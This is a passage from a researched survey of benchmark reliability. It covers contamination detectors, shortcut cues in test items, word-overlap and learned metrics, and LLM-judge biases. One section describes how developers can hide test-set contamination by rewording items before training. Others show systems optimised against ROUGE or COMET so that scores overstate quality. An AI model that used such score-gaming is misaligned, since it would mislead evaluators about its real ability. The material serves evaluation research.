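*p* = (1 + number of shuffles at least as likely as the published order) / (1 + number of shuffles).

If the auditor makes 99 shuffles and none is as likely as the published order, then *p* = (1 + 0)/(1 + 99) = 0.01. If four of the shuffles were at least as likely, *p* would be 0.05. For a model that hasn't seen the file, the published order is one of 100 arbitrary orders, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of ranking as the most likely.

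A *p* of 0.01 means that an auditor who tested 100 clean models would expect about one result this extreme, not that the model is 99% likely to be contaminated. Still, the result is better evidence of exposure than a Min-K% score, because the false-alarm rate is known in advance. It shows that the model saw the items in their published order and retained some trace of that order, but not that the model learned the answers or that its score is too high.

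With 99 shuffles, *p* cannot fall below 0.01, and much smaller values would need an impractical number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the file into blocks, typically 50. For each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from the log-probability of the published order. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference across blocks is above zero.

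To see how many copies of a test set a model must train on before the method can detect them, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and varying numbers of copies of ten test sets. With ten copies of a test set, the block version of the method gave *p*-values of two in a hundred billion or less. It did not detect a single copy, for which *p*-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.48. Detection became reliable at around four copies.

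Oren and colleagues then audited four open models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The clearest result was a *p* of 0.001 for Mistral 7B on a set of easy science questions, which they consider borderline given how many tests they ran. The test also flagged at least 14 of MMLU's subject files even for models that could not have seen them, which suggests that the questions in those files are in a meaningful order. They ask benchmark authors to shuffle their items before publication and to say that they did.

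A model that has seen the test can still get a high *p*. It may have seen the file only once or twice, or the developer may have shuffled the items before training, which is routine in fine-tuning. A model that learned from scattered forum posts or from reworded questions would also get a high *p*. *Pretraining Data Exposure in Large Language Models*, a March 2026 survey by Tong, Sun and Nguyen, still lists reworded, partial and rare exposure among the hardest cases for any method.

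### How a model reacts to more of the same

A newer method, Contamination Detection via Context (CoDeC), can detect some of these cases. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026) developed it at Nvidia and describe it in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*. It also requires token probabilities. The auditor measures the average log-probability of an item on its own, then again with another item from the same benchmark in front of it. If the benchmark is new to the model, the extra item usually raises the probability by showing the benchmark's typical style and vocabulary. If the model has trained on the benchmark, the extra item adds little information about style and can disrupt the model's recall, so the probability often falls. The CoDeC score is the percentage of items for which the probability falls.

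Zawalski and colleagues tried this on 13 models whose training data is public. CoDeC separated datasets the models had trained on from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K%. These figures are for whole datasets, which are easier to classify than the single passages that Fu and colleagues used. They may also overstate how well CoDeC works, since many of the training datasets were general text such as Wikipedia articles, while many of the unseen ones were benchmarks. In a second experiment without this weakness, the group fine-tuned four models on individual datasets, including ones the models hadn't seen before, and the CoDeC score rose above 90% each time.

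The group treats scores above 80% as a warning sign, scores below 60% as no evidence of contamination, and scores in between as ambiguous. It also recommends comparing several models on the same benchmark, because a very varied dataset can score up to 60% even when it is new to the model. Most of the 40-plus recent models it checked scored well below the warning level on common benchmarks. GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset, but its CoDeC scores are meaningless because OpenAI had trained it so heavily for chat and reasoning that it kept predicting the end of the text and the start of a dialogue.

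CoDeC detects familiarity with a kind of item, whether that familiarity comes from the test itself, a reworded copy or practice material. This makes it harder to evade by rewording, but a high score doesn't prove that the model saw a particular item. After fine-tuning on some MMLU questions, a model also got a high CoDeC score on MMLU questions it hadn't seen. The method also doesn't measure how many points the familiarity added to the model's test score.

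### Asking the model to finish the question

An auditor who can see only a model's answers can test for memorisation directly with prompted completion. The auditor names the benchmark, gives the first part of an item and asks for the rest, then repeats the request without naming the benchmark to check how much the model could have guessed. OpenAI used a more elaborate version of this method when it questioned three models about SWE-bench Verified.

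If a model recites a long and distinctive passage word for word, it has almost certainly memorised it. Failure to recite the passage is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't seen it. The studies that Fu and colleagues reviewed found that models usually need repeated exposure before they can reproduce a text, and that larger models do so more readily. A model may also have learned the test items without the benchmark's name, in which case including the name in the prompt won't help it recall them.

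Multiple-choice versions don't require exact recall. In one, the auditor shows the model an item and three copies with some words replaced by synonyms, then asks which is the original. Samuel, Zhou and Zou (2024) point out in *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* that the altered copies often sound unnatural. A model can then choose the original because it reads better, even if it has never seen it.

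### Comparing scores on old and new items

None of these methods measures how much a score is inflated. To measure that, an auditor has to compare the score with one on new items, such as GSM1k for GSM8K. This is difficult because the new items may be harder or easier than the old ones.

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) corrects for this using 20 reference models. It tests them on both the original benchmark and a comparison benchmark, then fits a curve that predicts the original score from the comparison score. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the comparison benchmark and 72% on the original. The curve predicts only 37% on the original, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. To estimate the uncertainty, the paper repeats the calculation many times with random resamples of the models and items.

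The meaning of a drop in score depends on the comparison benchmark. If the score falls on reworded copies of the same items, the model has learned their exact wording. If it falls on new items written in the same way, the model has learned those particular problems. If it falls only on a different benchmark for the same skill, the model may have learned patterns specific to one test, as Olmo 3 seemed to do with MuSR, or the two benchmarks may test different things. For example, Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 39 points higher on GSM8K than predicted from its score on MathQA, another mathematics benchmark. But GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, whereas the MathQA test required an immediate multiple-choice answer.

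The group checked ConStat on 61 models that it had deliberately trained on test items or rewordings of them. Using new items, ConStat detected 98.4% of the models and closely estimated how much their scores were inflated. Using reworded items, it detected 89.1% of the 46 models that had trained on the original wording. Since all 61 models had trained on test material, these figures measure how many cases ConStat misses, but not how often it wrongly flags a clean model.

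ConStat estimated that Mistral 7B's score of 39.0% on GSM8K was 8.3 points too high, and that Llama 3 70B's 69.0% on ARC, a science benchmark, was 7.6 points too high. These estimates are relative to the reference models, so if those models' scores are inflated too, ConStat will underestimate the inflation. It also can't identify the cause, because leaked items, heavy practice and choosing the best of many versions of a model can all produce the same gap.

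| Method | What the auditor needs | What a positive result supports | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram search | Training data | The model saw the item | Someone reworded or translated it |
| Min-K% | Token probabilities | The model may have seen the item | The text is easy to predict, or the model saw it only in pre-training |
| Order test | Token probabilities | The model saw the file in its published order | There were few copies, or someone shuffled the items |
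| CoDeC | Token probabilities | The model is familiar with this kind of item | The items are very varied, or chat training distorts the probabilities |
| Prompted completion | Answers only | The model memorised the item | The model learned the item but can't recite it |
| ConStat | Answers only | The score is inflated | The reference models have inflated scores too, or the comparison benchmark tests something else |

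### When the detectors disagree

Some disagreement between the methods is expected, since they test for different things. Samuel and colleagues applied five of them to four models and eight benchmarks and found hardly any agreement, with a correlation of at most 0.32 between any two. For example, Claude 3 picked out the original wording of GSM8K test problems 91% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Yet it couldn't complete any of the ten problems it was given, and it identified the next problem in the file only 16% of the time when given four options.

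The group also ran the detectors on a model with known contamination. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on varying shares of six benchmarks, with worked solutions in place of the original answers. No detector's results tracked the amount of contamination. After training on the entire MMLU sample, the model picked out the original wording 33% of the time, up only from 29%, and the *p*-value from the order test went from 0.99 to 0.81, still far from significant. However, to save computing time, they ran the order test on only 100 items per dataset, far fewer than Oren and colleagues used, which made it less likely to detect contamination.

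Their Min-K% values are probably missing a minus sign, since the logarithm of a probability can't be positive. They report that the values fell after fine-tuning, for example from 7.40 to 5.46 on MMLU, and find this surprising because contamination should make the text more likely. With the minus sign restored, the values rose, so the text did become more likely. The method still fails, because the values shifted by a similar amount for the GSM8K test set, which the model had not trained on.

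### Developers who want to hide it

In their fine-tuning experiments, Dekoninck and colleagues also tested whether a developer could avoid detection by having GPT-4 reword the test items before training on them. They compared seven detectors, each set to wrongly flag 5% of unseen items. When models had trained five times on the original wording, the best detector identified about 40% of the items. For the reworded items, no detector identified more than 7.5%, barely above the 5% expected by chance.

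Training on reworded test items raised scores, though less than training on the original wording did. Llama 3.1's score on the items rose from 55.1% to 64.0% after training on reworded items, compared with 92.7% after training on the originals. Mistral 7B gained the most from reworded items, at 15 points. Comparing the models' scores on original and newly reworded items didn't reveal this training either, because the models had learned to handle rewordings.

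ConStat, from the same research group, is harder to fool if the auditor uses entirely new items, because the developer would then have to improve the model's results on problems it hasn't seen. Even then, the model may improve only on one style of test, so a different benchmark for the same skill is still worth including.

### Whether reinforcement learning hides the traces

The extensive reinforcement learning that many current models go through after fine-tuning can unintentionally hide contamination. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on half the items of six benchmarks, with worked solutions from a stronger model. Its average score was 47.2%, compared with 38.4% after fine-tuning on clean data. At this point, some of the ten detectors they tried worked fairly well. The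 best, which assumes access to data like the training data, had an AUC of 89%, and several simpler ones had AUCs of around 73%.

They then briefly trained the contaminated model with reinforcement learning on clean problems. The detectors became less accurate, and more training made them worse still. But the model's score remained inflated at 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for a model that had gone through the same stages with clean data. The contaminated model had therefore kept much of its unfair advantage while losing the traces that the detectors rely on.

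Those traces are differences in confidence between seen and unseen items. Reinforcement learning made the model more confident in general, and the two kinds of item became harder to tell apart. The difference remained when Wang and colleagues used a simpler procedure that trains the model on its own successful answers, so more training on clean data doesn't explain the change by itself. The difference shrank when they added a correction that many reinforcement-learning methods use to limit how far each update can change the model. They expect that after longer training the detectors would do no better than guessing, but they tested at most 156 steps.

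Contamination was even harder to detect in a finished reasoning model that had been fine-tuned on test questions with worked reasoning. Most detectors did little better than chance, although the model's test scores rose considerably. The model had also become more confident about similar questions it hadn't seen, so the detectors had little difference between seen and unseen questions to measure.

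Test items can also enter during reinforcement learning, as the ZebraLogic puzzles did with Olmo 3. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that existing detectors perform close to chance on this kind of contamination, and that a new method, Self-Critique, improves the AUC by up to 30%. Contamination may affect scores less in reinforcement learning than in fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found no significant benefit from including test questions in a short run of reinforcement learning, though a commercial developer would train for much longer.

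In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) measure how a model's internal representation of a question changes from layer to layer, instead of using its output probabilities. They find that questions from the reinforcement-learning data show a recognisable pattern that includes greater sensitivity to small changes in the input. Their method outperforms detectors that use only the output, but it requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can use it on a commercial model only if the developer allows it.

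## High scores without the skill: cues in questions and text-similarity metrics

A model can score well on a test it has never seen and still lack the skill being tested. The wording of a question may give the answer away, or the scoring formula may give high scores to the wrong text. Searching the training data won't reveal either problem, because neither involves leaked test questions or answers.

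### Cues in crowd-written sentences

The classic example comes from natural language inference, in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). This should require reading the premise. But in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it chose the right label for 67.0% of the test items in SNLI, a large inference dataset. Always giving the most common label would have scored 34.3%.

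The cues came from the way people wrote the items. The creators of SNLI showed paid online workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one entailed, one neutral and one contradictory hypothesis. The workers developed quick routines. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock, the entailed hypothesis is that at least three people are there, the neutral one is that she sells the sticks to support her family, and the contradiction is that she is not taking money for them. Across the dataset, vague numbers suggest entailment, added purposes suggest neutrality, and words such as "nobody" suggest contradiction. The instructions probably contributed, because their sample entailment turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors", and both words became strong signs of entailment.

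Gururangan and colleagues call these patterns annotation artefacts. To see how much the artefacts helped full inference models, they split the test set by whether the hypothesis-only classifier had found the right label. The best of three models scored 93.4% on the items the classifier got right and 72.7% on the others. Items with artefacts may also have been easier in other ways, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much the models relied on the artefacts.

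Replacing the crowd workers with a language model does not solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) tested two hypothesis-only classifiers trained on SNLI. They scored 64% and 72% on SNLI's own items, but 82% and 88% on items written by GPT-4. GPT-4's items apparently contained the same cues as the crowd workers' items, and more consistently.

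### Answering from the options alone

The hypothesis-only classifier is a partial-input baseline. The evaluator hides part of the input that the task should require and checks whether the score falls to chance. For a multiple-choice test, the evaluator shows the model the options without the question. Given only the options for the gas item, a model might still guess "it doubles", because halving and quadrupling look like mistakes someone could make when working out that answer.

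*Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) reported that models given only the options beat a majority baseline in 11 of 12 cases, and recommended publishing this score alongside the normal one. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 newer models and found that all of them scored well above chance when given only the options. GPT-5 got 55.7% on the science benchmark ARC, where guessing gives about 25%.

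A model trained to find cues can find even more of them. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on items it hadn't trained on. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options instead of four, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the extra wrong ones. These seem to differ from the right answers in ways that a classifier can learn. Without the fine-tuning, the same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. So the options contain enough information to reach 41%, but an ordinary model may use much less of it.

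Answering without the question may also not always be a flaw. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger read the reasoning that models wrote when they saw only the options. Some of it plainly relied on a trick. One question asked which of a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle best demonstrates an exothermic reaction. Without seeing the question, one model correctly chose the engine, but its reason was that the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly picked the bottle.

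More often, the models used some knowledge of the subject, for example by working out what the question probably was. When a model tried this on ARC, its guess at the question matched the real one 83% of the time if it chose the right answer and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. A model that can reconstruct a science question from four options and then answer it probably knows some science, though the researchers could not rule out that the models had seen the questions in training.

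*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) applied this distinction to 12 benchmarks. It counted an item as having a shortcut only if strong models found the answer without seeing the question and also guessed the question wrongly. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, models could answer 83% of the items from the options alone, but only 6% counted as having shortcuts. The 6% is approximate because a language model judged whether the guessed question matched the real one, and it agreed with human annotators about 82% of the time. Removing the shortcut items from all 12 benchmarks did not change the ranking of the ten models compared.

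Even a test-taker who sees the question can gain from weak options, by ruling out the implausible ones. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) measures this gain by pooling the options of several questions. For example, a model might get five questions about one passage and a single list of all 20 options, and have to match each question to its answer. A model that recognises the right answers should still find them, but one that had been eliminating three poor options per question now faces many more plausible ones. The chance of guessing all five correctly also falls, from about 1 in 1,000 to (20 − 5)!/20!, or about 1 in 1.9 million.

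On QuALITY, a benchmark of questions about long passages, pooling lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's score from 95.5% to 92.3% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 70.4% to 46.7%. The usual format had greatly understated the gap between the two models. Pooling also changed the order of some models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b beat Gemma 3 12B by 3.5 points with separate options but lost by 2.1 points with pooled ones.

The longer list might have confused the weaker models, so Eltahir and colleagues also tried lists of the same length in which every wrong option was the right answer to some unrelated question. All the text models then did at least as well as in the ordinary format. This is good evidence that plausible wrong options caused the drop. But they turned off extended reasoning where they could, so the effect may differ for models as people normally use them.

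### The order of the options

Someone who knows the answer should choose it wherever it appears in the list. In *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024) tested this on ten open models by shuffling the text of the options while keeping the letters in order. They gave credit only when a model answered a question correctly in both the original and the shuffled version, and averaged the results over two shuffles. As a share of the original score, the losses ranged from 6.2% for Llama 3 70B Instruct, which fell from 80.3% to 75.3%, to 27.2% for Falcon 40B Instruct, which fell from 54.7% to 39.8%.

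The losses show that some of the original correct answers depended on the order. Lucky guesses are an obvious reason, since a guess that is right the first time is often wrong the second. The losses don't show that MMLU's published order is unusually favourable, because under this rule a score can never rise.

Later models are still sensitive to the order of answer options. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, moved the options of 1,140 MMLU questions through every position. GPT-4.1 mini changed its answer at least once on 20% of the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 23%, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 55%. Asking Llama to reason first almost stopped its accuracy from depending on the position of the right answer, cutting the standard deviation between positions from 5.6 points to 0.8. But it still changed its answer on 53% of the questions. The changes no longer favoured any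 one position, so comparing only the average accuracy at each position would have missed them.

A model's preference for one answer position matters most when the correct answers are unevenly distributed across positions. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) built four-option TruthfulQA items by listing the correct answer first, followed by three wrong ones. In this default order, the answer to all 679 items was A, so a model that favoured the first option would have gained points. The study also tested five other orders and recalculated its main results without TruthfulQA.

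The position of the correct answer may matter little when a strong model does an easy task. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) reports a test in which a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.98% with four options and 98.98% with a hundred, and position had very little effect. On harder questions, evaluators can run the test with the options in several orders and report how often the model's answer changes as well as its average score, though this makes the test longer.

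### Contrast sets

Shuffling leaves an item's wording intact, along with any cues in it. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes that benchmark authors make small edits to test items that change the right answer. In the gas item, an author could replace the sealed, rigid container with a cylinder whose piston slides freely. The pressure then stays the same, so the answer becomes B. A model that chose C because of the options will now be wrong. The strictest way to score such a contrast set is to give credit only if the model gets every version right.

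The group did this for ten datasets, covering tasks from film reviews to reading comprehension, and the scores of leading models of the time fell by up to 25%. For many of the datasets, one person could produce around 1,000 edited items in about a week of work. Writing these edits takes more judgement than changing names and numbers by template, as GSM-Symbolic does for school mathematics, because each edit has to test the intended skill. A poor result on a contrast set shows that a model doesn't fully have the skill, but a good result doesn't prove that it does, because the set includes only a few of the possible edits.

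Gardner and colleagues wrote the edits without checking how models answered them, to avoid targeting one model's particular weaknesses. Such targeting is the main risk of the more automated alternative.

### Filtering out what a model finds easy

Adversarial filtering removes benchmark items that a chosen model answers too easily. A common method is AFLite, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced for a benchmark about resolving ambiguous pronouns and *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) applied to other datasets. The rationale is that an item probably contains a cue if a simple classifier can find its answer. AFLite uses a language model to convert each item into an embedding, then trains simple classifiers on random portions of the data and has them predict the labels of the remaining items. It discards the items that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats the training and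 filtering until few such items are left.

Benchmark designers can also have people write items while testing them against a model, and reward the writers for questions the model gets wrong. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) collected an inference benchmark this way over three rounds. Models that read only the hypothesis did poorly on it, as intended. But in the second and third rounds, a strong model that read both the premise and the hypothesis did little better. The items were so hard for models of that kind that their scores barely showed whether they used the premise.

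In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured how much the result depends on the filtering model by running AFLite with 18 models on four datasets. On MultiNLI, a later dataset similar to SNLI that covers more genres of text, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%.

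The models' ranking changed with the choice of filter, partly because their scores were so close together. Models built on the same base as the filter also scored lower than their ability would predict, because the filter had selected items that were hard for that base. A developer whose model was used as the filter would therefore be at a disadvantage, and a rival with a different kind of model could move up the ranking without being better. The filter also kept a disproportionate share of the items on which human annotators had disagreed, so the comparison depended heavily on the questions with the least certain answers.

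Filtering may also fail to remove the cues. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes filtering a set of judicial examination questions to drop those that a model could answer from the options alone. On the 67.8% that remained, the filtering model scored 20.4% from the options alone, which is below chance, but GPT-5.6, which was not used for filtering, scored 51.5%. Similarly, GoldenSwag is a subset of the commonsense benchmark HellaSwag, selected to be harder to answer from the options. The classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained on options alone scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

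Removing items can create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction that contains the word "no" makes the word a sign of the other two labels. They suggest balancing such words across the labels instead. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) likewise argues for repairing the faults directly, with consistent labels, enough items to detect real differences and good coverage of the skill. A model's failures can help identify items worth inspecting, but they are a poor basis on their own for deciding which items belong in the test.

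### Free answers checked against a reference

The most direct way to eliminate cues in the answer options is to leave the options out. Chandak and colleagues do this with a method they call answer matching. The model sees only the question and writes an answer. A second language model then receives the question, this answer and the reference answer, and decides whether the two answers match. This second model has a narrower task than most LLM judges, which have to work out for themselves whether an answer is correct.

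To test it, they used problems from MATH, where a program can check the answers. They measured agreement with the program using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. A matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97, while the far larger DeepSeek v3, judging without the reference answer, scored 0.72. Results from a multiple-choice version of the same problems scored only 0.26, mostly because the model picked the right option for problems it couldn't solve without seeing the options. On questions from GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, the best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did.

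Scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20 points for the models tested, and several models changed rank, so the format seems to help some models more than others. The rank changes matter for the argument by Hardt, who co-wrote the study, that a benchmark can rank models correctly even when the scores are wrong.

Answer matching works only for questions with one correct answer that doesn't depend on the options. More than half of the questions the group examined did not qualify, and those that did were more often from science and mathematics. The group did not test whether a model could fool the matcher, for example by giving a vague answer or several at once. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that an unusually high score only on answer matching would look suspicious.

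### Counting shared words

A translation or summary has many correct versions, so a program cannot grade one simply by looking for the reference answer. Giving credit for a partial match can also make a model look better than it is. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) trained a small model to write database queries without showing it the database's column names, which it should have needed. It still got 93.5% of the table and column names right, compared with 99.1% for a model that could see them. The difference was much larger for complete queries, where it got 72.1% right, compared with 94.0%.

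For translation, the best-known measure of partial similarity is BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced in 2002. It compares a system's output, the candidate, with one or more human translations, the references. For each length *n* from one to four, it calculates a precision *p*ₙ, the share of the candidate's *n*-word runs that also occur in a reference. Because a candidate could otherwise get perfect one-word precision by repeating a common word, BLEU clips the count of each run to the most times it occurs in any one reference. If the only reference is "the drug is safe for children", the candidate "the the the the the the" gets a one-word precision of 1/6 instead of 6/6.

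A very short candidate could also get high precision by including only the safest words. BLEU therefore multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty (BP) is 1 if the candidate is longer than the reference, and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) otherwise, where *r* and *c* are the lengths of the reference and the candidate. The candidate "the drug" has perfect precision for single words and two-word sequences, but with a six-word reference its brevity penalty is e^(1 − 6/2), or about 0.14.

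Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE in 2004 for evaluating summaries. It puts more weight on recall, the share of the reference that appears in the candidate. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. Researchers often report the F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which combines precision *P* and recall *R*.

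Choosing a system by ROUGE can favor one that reverses the reference's meaning over one that paraphrases it correctly. Suppose the reference is "the drug is safe for children" and one system writes "the drug is not safe for children". The output contains all six words of the reference, so ROUGE-1 recall is 1. Six of the output's seven words match, so precision is 6/7 and F1 is 0.92. ROUGE-L gives the same scores because the six words are in the right order. A second system writes "Kids can take this medicine without risk", which is a correct paraphrase but scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

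BLEU penalises the extra word more, since "not" breaks up the longer runs. The two-word precision is 4/6, the three-word precision is 2/5, and no four-word run matches. But the paraphrase matches nothing, so BLEU does not score it any higher. Researchers usually calculate BLEU over a whole test set, where such errors can partly cancel out, and additional references can cover more acceptable wordings. Even so, Chandak and colleagues report that such word-overlap metrics agree only weakly with human judgement.

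### What learned metrics repair

BERTScore, introduced by Zhang, Kishore and colleagues in 2020, compares meanings instead of exact words. A language model turns each word or word piece into an embedding that reflects its context. The program pairs each embedding in the candidate with the most similar one in the reference, and vice versa, then calculates precision and recall from the similarities. "Kids" can therefore match "children", which largely solves the problem with paraphrases. BERTScore has more trouble with negation. Every word in "the drug is safe for children" still has a close counterpart in the negated version, and only "not" lacks one, so a dangerous error may lower the score very little.

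COMET, which Rei, Stewart and colleagues published in the same year, is trained on human ratings to predict how a person would rate a translation, given the original text and a reference translation. Such a metric can learn that some small differences are serious, but only from errors in the rated translations it was trained on, so a system that produces unusual errors can expose what it has missed. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) found that COMET was not sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names. Further training on artificial examples of these errors did not fully remove the weakness.

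### Tuning a system to its metric

Errors in a metric matter more once developers use it to build their systems. Suppose a developer generates 100 translations of a sentence and keeps the one with the highest score. If each score is the translation's quality *q* plus the metric's error *e*, the chosen translation will tend to have both a high *q* and a high *e*. Its score will therefore overstate its quality on average, even if the metric is accurate on ordinary translations. Reinforcement learning with the metric as the reward worsens the problem, because it trains the system to produce translations that the metric overrates.

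*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) showed that training a model to maximise ROUGE, a text-similarity metric, can raise its score while making its summaries less readable. Of the versions compared, the one trained by reinforcement learning for ROUGE alone had the highest ROUGE-1 score, but human readers rated its readability at 4.18 out of 10, compared with 6.76 for the version with ordinary training. A version that combined the two methods scored nearly as well on ROUGE and got 7.04 for readability, so optimising the metric was useful when ordinary training kept the text readable.

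Translation systems can optimise a learned metric even without a reference translation. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, the system generates many candidates, scores each one using the others as references, and picks the one with the highest average score. This often produces better translations, but the same metric can no longer measure the improvement without bias.

Evaluating translations with a different metric from the one used to select them doesn't fully remove the bias. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) compared metric scores with human ratings. Learned metrics overrated translations selected with the same metric. They also overrated translations selected with other learned metrics, presumably because the metrics share some errors. Translations selected using several metrics together received better human ratings than those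 selected using one.

The problem now affects the field's main competition, the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi and colleagues (2025) warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that use such selection methods. Tencent reported that its Hunyuan-MT models came first in 30 of 31 language pairs. Their training reward included XCOMET, a successor to COMET, and the automatic ranking also used a version of XCOMET. The ranking used other metrics too, so the overlap doesn't show how much of the lead came from tuning. The organisers based the official ranking on human evaluation instead.

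## Language models as graders and how they are fooled

Metrics that compare a response's wording with a reference answer can't grade most of what people ask chatbots for. A request for help with a difficult email has many good answers, and most share few words with any reference. Evaluators therefore leave much of this grading to LLM judges.

In pairwise judging, the judge picks the better of two answers to the same question. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons that it wins, usually against one fixed reference model. In rubric scoring, the judge scores a single answer against written criteria. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses pairwise judging on 805 instructions, and Arena-Hard-Auto uses it on 500. MT-Bench has 80 questions, and the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10.

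Language-model judges are cheap and fast, whereas collecting enough human votes on a new model may take weeks or months. They can also agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) quotes AlpacaEval figures showing that GPT-4 matched the majority of human annotators 69.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for an individual annotator.

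How often a judge agrees with human preferences is a poor guide to whether it can recognise a correct answer. In *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), 21 judges agreed with human experts on 79% to 85% of the MT-Bench comparisons in which the experts had chosen a winner. On JudgeBench, whose labels depend on correctness, agreement varied much more between judges, from 65% to 96%.

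### Position bias and swapped answers

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Evaluators measure it by running every comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time. Over both runs, an unbiased judge should choose each position half the time. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that judges ranged from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose one position 50.2% of the time, to Qwen 3 8B, which chose one position 69.2% of the time. Repeating the test with the answers in the same order would not have exposed Qwen's bias, because it gave almost exactly the same verdicts each time.

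A judge's bias on one task does not reliably predict its bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a departure of only 0.041 on MT-Bench. But when *BayesJudge* (2026) used it to compare summaries, it chose the same position in both orders 795 times, and 794 of those choices were the second position. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that swapping the order of the summaries reversed 24% of verdicts for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. These judges had to pick a winner, so some reversals may have come from summaries of nearly equal quality.

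The usual defence against position bias is to judge each pair of answers in both orders and average the results. If the judge picks the first answer both times, each model gets one win and the bias cancels out. However, these split pairs pull the win rate towards 50%. Suppose the judge splits on half of all pairs, and one model wins 80% of the rest. Its reported win rate is 65%, so the two models look closer than they are. Judging both orders also doubles the number of calls to the judge.

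Rubric scoring can have a similar problem, since the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores or criteria may affect the result. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests for this by rotating the list of scores so that each score appears equally often in every position.

### Length bias and the length-controlled win rate

Length bias, a preference for longer answers regardless of their content, is hard to separate from a reasonable preference for detail. In the AlpacaEval data, GPT-4 chose the longer answer 68% of the time, but human annotators chose it 64% of the time.

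AlpacaEval 2.0 corrects for length with a method that Yann Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model that wrote the answer, the difference in length between its answer and the reference model's, and the difficulty of the instruction:

P(win) = σ(model term + length term + instruction term)

The function σ converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The length-controlled win rate is the average of the fitted regression's predicted probabilities over all the instructions, with the length term set to zero. It estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the reference model's.

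This removes most of the reward for padding. It also removes some credit from a model whose answers are longer because they are more thorough, and it doesn't correct for other stylistic features, such as formatting or tone.

Length bias may have become less important. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all of them. They caution that they used a single judging prompt and turned off extended reasoning. The correlation is also surprisingly low, because a judge that agrees with people should share some of their preference for longer answers. Experiments that deliberately lengthen answers, described below, still show a clear effect.

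### Self-preference

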